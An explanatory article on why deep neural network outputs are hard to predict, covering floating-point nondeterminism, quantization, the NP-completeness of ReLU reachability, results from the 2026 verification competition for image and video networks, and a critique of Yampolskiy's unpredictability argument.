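# Why the outputs of deep neural networks are hard to predict, and what this means for using them on images and video

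## What it means to predict a network's output

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on examples instead of writing them by hand. Such networks label photographs, find pedestrians in the view of a car's camera, recognise actions in video and forecast the weather. The weights usually stay the same after training, and the network then turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions.

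The people who build a network cannot say in advance what it will output on most of the images it will process, or which of those outputs will be wrong. They often call the network unpredictable, but they use the word for several different problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Inside a trained network

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the strength of red, green and blue). The network passes this list through a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the standard definition of a layer, which turns a list x into a new list f(Ax + b), where A is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and f is a simple fixed function. Each unit in the layer multiplies every incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products and an offset, and applies f to the total. A common choice of f is the ReLU (rectified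 linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear f such as this, a stack of any number of layers could compute only weighted sums of its inputs, plus offsets.

Bollig gives two networks small enough to work through by hand, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which algebra shows is always equal to the larger input. The other has the same layout, but its weights include 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and its purpose is much less clear. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it also seems to return roughly the larger input. But for (93, 4) it outputs about 96.5, and for (−3, −2), where the larger input is −2, it outputs 0.07. The first three results gave no sign of these errors, and a reader could see all nine weights and still miss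 them without doing the arithmetic. By comparison, ResNet50V2, one of the image classifiers that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran on small computers in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, has 25.6 million weights.

Training sets those millions of weights automatically, starting from random values. It uses a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, such as a photograph with the word "dog". A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Calculus gives the direction in which a slight change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program moves all the weights a little in that direction, then repeats the process with the next examples. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes the goal as an automated search for a function that approximates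 the true one behind the data. Because the search uses only the examples, it doesn't directly set the network's output for any other image, and two runs from different random starts can produce networks that give different outputs for the same new image.

The same kind of network can perform tasks that differ in what counts as a correct answer. An image classifier computes one score per category. A function called softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the category with the largest number is the answer. Object detection is harder. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, defines it as a function from camera images to sets of bounding boxes. A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, or put the box in the wrong place. Video recognition takes a stack of frames and identifies the action they show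 or the path of each object through them. Forecasting produces numbers about the future, such as tomorrow's temperature or a cyclist's position in three seconds, so nobody can check the output when it appears.

### Four questions about one network

Many image classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 150,528 numbers. Each number has 256 possible levels, so there are 256^150,528 possible inputs, or about 10^362,500. A computer that had classified a billion images every second since the Big Bang would have classified about 4 × 10^26 of them. For a clip of 16 such frames, the exponent of 10 is 16 times larger, about 5.8 million.

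Nearly all of these inputs are coloured static that no camera will ever record, but it is hard to set them aside and consider only realistic pictures, because nobody can say exactly which inputs are realistic. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) uses this point against the argument that certain failures are too improbable among natural images to matter. He argues that nobody can estimate that probability without a suitable description of the space of natural images.

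Against that background, a person who wants to predict a network may be asking any of four things.

| Question | An answer, for a pedestrian detector | Where an answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| What will the network output on this image? | "One pedestrian, at the left edge" | Running the network |
| What can it output over a whole set of images? | "It finds this pedestrian at every brightness within these limits" | A mathematical proof, where one is feasible |
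| How often will it be right? | "On about 95 images in 100 from this camera" | A test on a labelled sample |
| Will it be right this time? | "This box really contains a person" | An independent check, or a confidence estimate in its place |

Anyone with the image and the weights can find the network's output by running it, usually in a fraction of a second, so no other method of prediction is needed. But before launch, a car maker is concerned with the images its cars will encounter next year, which it doesn't have yet. Running the network also doesn't show whether the output is correct. The practical problem therefore lies in the other three questions.

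Single-output prediction means saying what the network will output, or whether it will be right, on one particular input. Aggregate prediction means saying how often it will be right over many inputs. Success at aggregate prediction does not make single outputs predictable. A test may establish that a classifier is right on 95 images in 100, and that rate will hold for future images if they resemble the test images, but the test doesn't show which images the classifier will get wrong. Duede grants that good results on held-back examples give strong inductive support to a network's outputs, but adds that scientists in most fields require more than this before they accept a claim.

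### A calculator, a die and a weather model

Few people know what a pocket calculator will show for 4,817 × 9,263 before they press the key. In that narrow sense its output is as unknown as a network's, and it also has too many possible inputs to try one by one. This is not a problem in practice, because arithmetic determines the correct answer independently of the calculator. The answer must be 44,619,871, and anyone can confirm it with a pencil. When a result has too many digits to store, the IEEE 754 standard specifies how compliant hardware must round it. Arithmetic also covers whole sets of inputs at once. For example, the product of any two odd numbers is odd.

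No one can predict the next throw of a die, but the results of many throws follow a well-known pattern. Each result is a whole number from 1 to 6, and 600 throws of a fair die will give about 100 sixes, seldom fewer than 80 or more than 120. An image classifier gives the same label each time it is run on the same file, but it has nothing like a die's symmetry that determines how often the label is wrong. Scorzato distinguishes between statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty follows a known distribution, as with a die. All other uncertainty is systematic, and people can estimate it only by making further assumptions about the model. When a hospital applies a classifier to scans from a new machine, most of the uncertainty is systematic.

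A traditional weather model is a deterministic program based on the equations of physics. Its forecasts for next week still go wrong, largely because no one can measure the present state of the air exactly and the atmosphere magnifies small differences. A better program would not remove this uncertainty, because it lies in the world. Networks used for forecasting face it all the time, and some of it affects image recognition too. If a van completely hides a child, no choice of weights will recover the child from the pixels. But a network can also output "cat" for a photograph of a dog in plain view, which every human viewer agrees is a dog, and uncertainty in the world does not explain that error.

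Meteorologists can also interpret their model, because its variables stand for pressure, wind and humidity. Duede observes that we can inspect every weight in a network, but generally can't interpret the whole in terms of what it models. This opacity means that we can't explain why the network gives a particular output, which is different from being unable to predict that output. A meteorologist may understand why a storm's path is uncertain and still be unable to name the town it will hit. It is also possible to predict without understanding. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, treats predictability and explainability as separate requirements and points to scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs. Researchers can use them to forecast a larger network's average loss before training it, even though its inner workings remain obscure. These forecasts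 do not extend to single images.

### The missing specification

Nguyen notes that a network is software, made entirely of mathematics and code, so a theorist has a complete description of it. That description covers what the network computes, whereas a specification states, independently of the network, which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Multiplication has such a specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and argued that rules can capture such a category only in part.

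The rule is hard to write down as a condition on 150,528 numbers. It would have to include a person in a wheelchair, a person behind an umbrella and a child half hidden by a parked car, in sun, rain and headlights, and exclude a life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and remarks that anyone who could write such a definition would probably not need a neural network. The specification is missing because the rule is so hard to write, which is also why engineers turned to training.

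*The missing link* deals with this in theory by separating the task from the component. The task is an ideal function that gives the true boxes for every image, and the component is the network that approximates it. People know the ideal function's values only for images that someone has labelled. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a set of labelled images, however large, cannot stand in for a specification. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, while a training set is always incomplete, may not represent future inputs, and tends to contain few dangerous situations because these are rare.

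A pedestrian detector has no specification, and people cannot read the software. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much each of these problems limits verification and testing. They worked out which of the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, remain usable in each case, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. If people can read the software but it has no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If it has a specification but nobody can read it, only about a quarter of the verification methods remain usable, compared with 97% of the testing methods. Opacity therefore mainly hinders inspection, while a missing specification also hinders testing, because a tester has to know what the right output would have been.

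Narrower requirements are easier to state. Bollig gives the example of robustness, which means that small changes to an image should not change its label. This requirement is precise enough for mathematical proof, but a network could meet it and still label every dog as a cat.

### Whether a fixed network repeats itself

Mathematically, a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, but this may not hold exactly on a real computer. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the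 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides the work among many cores in whatever way is fastest.

Researchers disagree about why the order varies from one occasion to the next. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes this because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same bits each time. It attributes the variation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Later evidence favours the batch explanation. When Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in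 *Reproducible by Seed?*, replayed runs of six image generators exactly, the pictures matched bit for bit, but generating a picture in a batch instead of alone changed it in nearly every case.

The effect can be large when the output is long. Thinking Machines sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

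Rounding differences rarely change a classifier's output when that output is a single label. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, ran four image classifiers on 7,854 images at full 32-bit precision, varying the batch size, number of threads, software version and type of processor, and no label changed. The scores behind the labels can still change. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small classifier on one chip through two different execution programs, and all 1,000 outputs differed in their later digits while every label stayed the same. Rounding can change a label only when the two highest scores are nearly tied, which Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) confirmed for text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. The effect is intermediate in vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that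 repeated runs of one such model on 41 samples, with identical settings, differed in one or two answers each time.

Engineers cause a bigger change when they compress a network for a phone or a car by rounding its numbers to 8-bit integers. This is not run-time variation, because the compressed network computes a slightly different function. Its outputs may be more repeatable than the original's, because adding integers involves no rounding. In 8-bit form, the classifier that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested gave identical outputs on all their chips and under both execution programs. But a compressed network's outputs can differ from the original's even when its accuracy is similar. Among conversions that kept accuracy within a point of the original, Rane found that between 2.4% and 4.1% of labels had changed. One conversion of the classifier ResNet-50 corrected 102 errors and introduced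 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points although about 320 answers changed. Rane recommends comparing labels on the 200 images for which the original's top two scores are closest. That check detected all 40 of the converted image classifiers in which at least 0.5% of labels had changed.

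## Whether all outputs can be worked out in advance

A set of images is usually far too large to run a network on every image in it. Finding out what the network can output over the whole set requires analyzing the network's formula. This gives a complete answer for very small networks, but for larger ones the computation can become too large to carry out. Whether formal verification is practical depends on how fast the computation grows, since it requires a mathematical proof that the network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set.

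### A network small enough to solve by hand

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1, is a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output. What is the range of its outputs?

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible values at each point in the network. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5 because x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The difference between the two units is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

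These bounds are correct but loose, because the true range is 0 to 0.5. An output of −0.5 would require ReLU(x) = 0, which happens only at x = 0, and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, which happens only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it treats the two units as independent, although both receive the same x.

A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. Treating each combination of on and off units as a separate case gives the exact range of outputs. In f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the first unit is on over the whole range. When x is below 0.5, the second unit is off, so f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 0.5. When x is above 0.5, the second unit is on, so f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The network is linear within each case, so computers can find its highest and lowest outputs there quickly, even with many thousands of inputs.

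There can be too many cases to work through. Each undecided unit can be on or off, so n undecided units can mean 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though many of these combinations are contradictory and never occur. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses a standard bound for a single layer with m units and d inputs, where the number of cases grows no faster than mᵈ. This bound helps a great deal for a network with five inputs, but not for one with 150,528, because mᵈ is then far larger than 2ᵐ.

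### The reachability problem

Theorists study a general version of this question, called reachability. Given a network, a set of inputs and a set of outputs, with both sets described by linear inequalities, they ask whether any input in the first set produces an output in the second.

Checks on image classifiers have this form. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the inputs can be all images in which every pixel stays within a fixed distance of its value in one photograph, and the outputs can be those for which the decision is wrong. If no input leads to a wrong decision, the classifier labels every image in the set correctly. If one does, that input is a counterexample.

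Complexity theory classifies problems by how the computing time grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right hint. For example, a completed sudoku grid confirms that the puzzle has a solution, and it is easy to check even if it was hard to find. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every other problem in NP.

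Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) accepted the claim but repaired gaps they found in both halves of the proof. Their repairs show where the difficulty lies.

One half of the proof has to show that reachability belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the input as the hint, which can be checked by running the network and looking at the output. But inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and their proof did not show that a reasonably short input always suffices. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are on as the hint. Once that list is fixed, every unit is linear, as in the worked example, and a computer can find a suitable input in polynomial time if one exists. So the hard part is choosing which units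 are on, and if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem takes only polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange's longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), uses the same argument to derive the missing limit on the number of digits.

The other half of the proof shows that reachability is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It turns 3SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if any of the three inputs is 1 and 0 if all are 0. For 20 conditions, the results add up to 20 only if all the conditions hold. So deciding whether the network can output 20 is the same as solving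 the puzzle.

This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a small component, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), intended to detect any input that is not close to 0 or 1. It fails when ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, because both terms are zero and the input passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues later fixed this half in another way.

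The problem is hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese and colleagues proved a similar result for any input set that has some room in every direction, so choosing a more convenient set of this kind does not make the problem easy. Bournez and colleagues found that the problem is also hard for networks with only four units per layer. With six units per layer, they extended this result to smooth alternatives to ReLU, for a version of the problem that tolerates small errors.

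### What the hardness result implies

NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026, so any statement about the status of this one needs a date. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on 28 November that the question remained open, at least publicly, and that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had raised it by one point after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question.

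Aaronson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Froese and colleagues had relied on it to argue that an exponential-time method was essentially the best possible for a problem related to verification, deciding whether a ReLU layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. That argument has lost its basis, but their hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis. Even if P ≠ NP, it does not follow that verification must take exponential time, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

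If P = NP, a polynomial-time method for reachability would exist, but it might still be too slow to use. Basu and Sabin point out that a proof that P = NP would not necessarily provide a practical shortcut.

A reachability question can be hard to answer without being impossible. If a ReLU network processes each image once, a computer with enough time can answer any such question exactly by working through all the network's on-off combinations.

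### A network applied to its own output

That guarantee does not always hold when a network runs repeatedly on its own output. Bournez and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which a ReLU network with at most four units in each layer takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four new ones, which become its next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given region will ever lead to a given target region.

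Bournez and colleagues proved that such a network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. One of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position in its digits. Another stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third is working space. They write numbers in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3, because in binary 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number but would represent different tapes. This leaves a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, which lets a ReLU network read the leading digit even though its output can never jump.

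Most numbers between 0 and 1 also contain other digits and do not represent a tape. The fourth number starts at zero, and if the simulation ever reads an invalid digit, it rises above zero and stays there. A target region that requires the fourth number to be zero excludes these runs. As a result, the theorem applies to the solid regions that verification programs work with.

Questions about the repeated network are therefore as hard as questions about computer programs, and how hard they are depends on how many steps are allowed.

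| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A number comparable to the length of the problem's description | NP-complete | As hard as a single pass |
| A number written in ordinary digits, so that 13 digits can allow a trillion steps | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P = NP |
| No limit | Undecidable | No program can answer every such question |

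Bournez and colleagues conclude that verification takes more computation as depth or the number of steps grows, and that keeping a network narrow does not prevent this. The undecidable case assumes exact fractions with unlimited digits. On a real computer, four 32-bit numbers have at most 2¹²⁸ combinations, so the sequence must eventually repeat and a long enough calculation would give an answer. The model also receives no input after the start, unlike a car's controller, which gets a new camera frame at every step. Undecidability does not affect a classifier that labels each photograph once. In video and forecasting, errors that build up over repeated steps are a more immediate problem than undecidability.

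### How verification programs work

Trained image classifiers might be much easier to verify than the theory suggests. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. Chip designers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems. The way to find out whether trained classifiers are easier is to try to verify some.

The most successful method combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation improves on interval arithmetic by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. In the worked example, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between x − 0.5 and 0.5x when x is between 0 and 1. Substituting the lower line gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Substituting the upper line gives f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never below 0. Because the bounds are expressions in x rather than fixed numbers, the x terms can be combined, which gives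 the exact range, 0 to 0.5, without splitting into cases.

The bounds depend on which lines are chosen. Zero is also a valid lower line for ReLU(x − 0.5), but it would give an upper bound of 1 instead of 0.5. The program α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, adjusts the lines automatically to tighten the final bounds.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true function accumulate from layer to layer, and the final bounds may be too loose to rule out a wrong output. The program then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into two branches, one with an undecided unit "on" and one with it "off". Each branch has tighter bounds. The program keeps splitting any branch whose bounds don't exclude every wrong output. With n undecided units there can be as many as 2ⁿ branches, but a small number of splits is often enough. Verification programs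 usually also search for a counterexample by changing the image in the direction that most favours a wrong label. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which worst-case hardness did not prevent verification. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University took six image classifiers and used α,β-CROWN to try to settle 10,000 questions about each, one for every test image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Only 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or 5%, timed out.

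But these networks were unusual because they had been trained to be provably robust. One of them correctly classified 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. It provably kept the correct label on 66.0% of the test images when every colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its full range. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the provable share fell to 60.3% and the timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Ordinary classifiers reach well over 95% accuracy on the same images. Engineers can therefore build networks that are fairly easy to verify, but so far these have been less accurate than ordinary ones.

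### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on networks of almost any size, but it does not give certainty. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common label. A slight change to the original image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies that receive each label cannot change much.

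If the noise is Gaussian, no change to the input smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the winning label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the winning label's share of the votes, which must be more than half, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. This is enough to cover a single colour value going from zero to full strength, but if the change is spread evenly over 150,528 numbers, each can change by only 0.003, which is less than one brightness level.

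The size of the network hardly matters because the method never examines the weights. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because the program has to estimate p from a sample, often of thousands of runs per image, so the result holds only with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. The guarantee also applies only to the voting procedure, not the original network, and the noise usually lowers accuracy. Two programs in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offered both exact guarantees and probabilistic ones based on a different statistical method, conformal prediction.

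### What the 2026 competition solved

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which organisers run verification programs on the same questions with comparable hardware and fixed time limits. A program gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

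The results for α,β-CROWN on the vision benchmarks, from the report by Ladner and colleagues, varied much more than that total suggests.

| Benchmark | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Handwritten digits under artificial slanting | 72 | 64 | 8 | 100% |
| YOLO-type detector with two varying inputs | 39 | 11 | 28 | 100% |
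| Indoor objects under camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 92% |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 200 categories | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Simple classifiers of digits and small photographs | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, 100 categories | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
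| Classifiers trained for provable robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63% |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

A program can settle a large share of the questions without showing that the networks are safe, because a counterexample also settles a question. No program proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, and every question that α,β-CROWN settled about them ended in a counterexample. The shares also do not show how often verification succeeds on typical images, because for several benchmarks contributors removed questions that a simple method could already prove, to keep the competition difficult.

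Comparing three sets of networks shows what makes verification easy or hard. The aircraft benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units, about 13,000 parameters (weights and offsets) and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. When researchers first posed the 186 questions, some runs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

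The vision transformers are only about five times as large, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, but they take 3,072 inputs. A transformer divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others, which involves more complicated functions than ReLU. Full-size vision transformers commonly have around 86 million parameters. Those in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and colour values could change by no more than 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of the 200 questions.

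Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but there are good reasons to doubt this. The benchmark leaves out images for which a search had found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as a collision-avoidance network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. The choice of properties explains much of this result. Some allowed only one pixel to change, and others allowed changes to all 150,528 colour values. If a single pixel changes slightly, most ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout, so few are undecided. According to Sälzer and Lange's analysis, the undecided units make the problem hard, so a large network with a very small input set can be easier to verify than a small network with a larger one.

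A computer proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Many programs also treat arithmetic as exact, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so an input very close to a boundary can fall on either side. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having programs output complete proofs that separate software could check.

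### Pixels and pedestrians

When a program proves that a label is stable for changes of 1/255, the proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, because each of the 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move one level up or down. To a person, these images all look like the same photograph. If the pedestrian in it takes a step, puts on a dark coat or walks into shade, many pixels change by far more than one level, and the proof does not cover the new image.

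Repeating the proof for more photographs still leaves other images uncovered, because each proof covers only a small region around one photograph. Without a specification of what counts as a pedestrian, the proof also can't establish that the original label was right. It can rule out adversarial examples, which are nearly invisible changes that alter the answer, within the stated limit around each photograph.

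For detectors, the proven property can be even weaker. In the simplified YOLO benchmark, a property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this property and also report several people who are not there.

Some benchmarks try to describe physically meaningful changes. The indoor-object benchmark uses the images a camera would record as it moves or turns. In this benchmark, 99% of cases are settled, but example movements are only 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark puts an image generator in front of the network under test. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. An engineer can then ask about a range of distances instead of a range of pixel values, and only five inputs vary. But the proof applies only to images the generator can draw, and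 here too there is no mathematical way to check whether those include every real vehicle at that distance. A second network judges the distance in the generated image, so the proof is about whether the two networks agree.

The collision-avoidance networks avoid this difficulty because their inputs already have a physical meaning. An engineer can write a rule that covers every encounter with a distant, slower aircraft and obtain a proof about exactly those encounters. If the five input numbers came from a camera and another network, the proof would not cover mistakes in reading the image.

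### The argument from greater intelligence

Another argument that outputs cannot be foreseen concerns intelligence rather than computing time. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that intelligence itself sets a limit on prediction. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of an intelligent system, even if we know its goals. He accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. His five-step proof concerns superintelligent systems.

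1. A superintelligent system is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the system.
5. The person would then be as smart as a system that is smarter than any person. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

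The argument that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must match its ability is convincing, at least within one task, if the person works unaided and at the same speed as the system. Yampolskiy gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose developers did not know which moves it would make. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move at the board could play those moves and so play as well as Deep Blue.

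A predictor who has help can predict a system's outputs without being as intelligent as the system. A person with a copy of a chess program can run it on the current position and see its next move without understanding chess or getting any better at it. Someone who spent a year doing the same arithmetic with pencil and paper would also predict the move correctly, but nobody would call that person as intelligent as a system that does it in a second. Yampolskiy could answer that running a copy does not count as prediction. His argument would then apply only to the unaided mind, and a pocket calculator would also count as unpredictable by that standard.

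Yampolskiy could also answer that a copy is useless until someone knows what inputs the system will receive. That is true, and the car maker has this problem with next year's images, but the problem has nothing to do with intelligence. A classifier that labels a dog as a cat is less able than the person looking at the photograph, yet its output was still hard to predict. According to a passage Yampolskiy himself quotes, a system less competent than a human might be unpredictable because it searches parts of a problem that humans find difficult.

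Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to programs that may run forever. A network that makes a single pass always stops after a fixed number of operations, and reachability for such a ReLU network is decidable, although deciding it can be slow. Bournez and colleagues show that undecidability returns when a network runs on its own output without a limit.

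A limit on an AI system's behaviour can be proved without predicting any particular action. The 139 proofs about collision-avoidance networks cover whole regions of inputs, and nobody had to list the outputs for them. Similarly, a programmer can make sure that a chess program plays only legal moves without knowing which ones it will play. Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible therefore does not follow from unpredictability.

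Others have replied that we can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, and Yampolskiy quotes several of them. Contributors to Arbital, a website that covered AI alignment, write that as a program becomes more intelligent, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that we could infer a good deal about the world a superintelligence would bring about from its creators' values. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found something similar in simple grid-based programs. Predicting these programs in detail requires a full simulation, but in some cases a much simpler rule correctly described their large-scale behaviour.

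Yampolskiy grants that a system's overall behaviour is often predictable, but argues that any goal can be reached in many ways, most of which have harmful side effects. Knowing that a system will reach its goal is therefore not enough to show that it will do so safely. This hardly matters in chess, where only the result counts and the rules limit every move. The problem is serious for a self-driving car, whose passengers may be sure of reaching the station without knowing whether the car will brake for a cyclist on the way.

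The reply also assumes that the system is good at its task. People expect a strong chess program to win because it has often won before, which is an aggregate prediction based on its record. For an image classifier, the move and the outcome are the same single label, so foreseeing a good outcome would require already knowing that the label will be right.

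## Why the training data do not settle the outputs

A proof or a test applies to one set of weights, but training on the same data could have produced many others. Repeating a training run from a different random start usually produces a network with almost the same test score but somewhat different answers. The training data alone therefore don't determine how a network will label a new image.

A small model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how different weights can fit the same training data but give different outputs on new inputs. In every training example, the two inputs are equal and the correct output is the same number, so (1, 1) should give 1 and (2, 2) should give 2. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these examples perfectly, and more examples of the same kind would not narrow the choice. Test examples from the same source also have equal inputs, so testing on them can't distinguish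 between these weights either. But for the new input (1, 3), the weights (1, 0) give 1 and the weights (0, 1) give 3.

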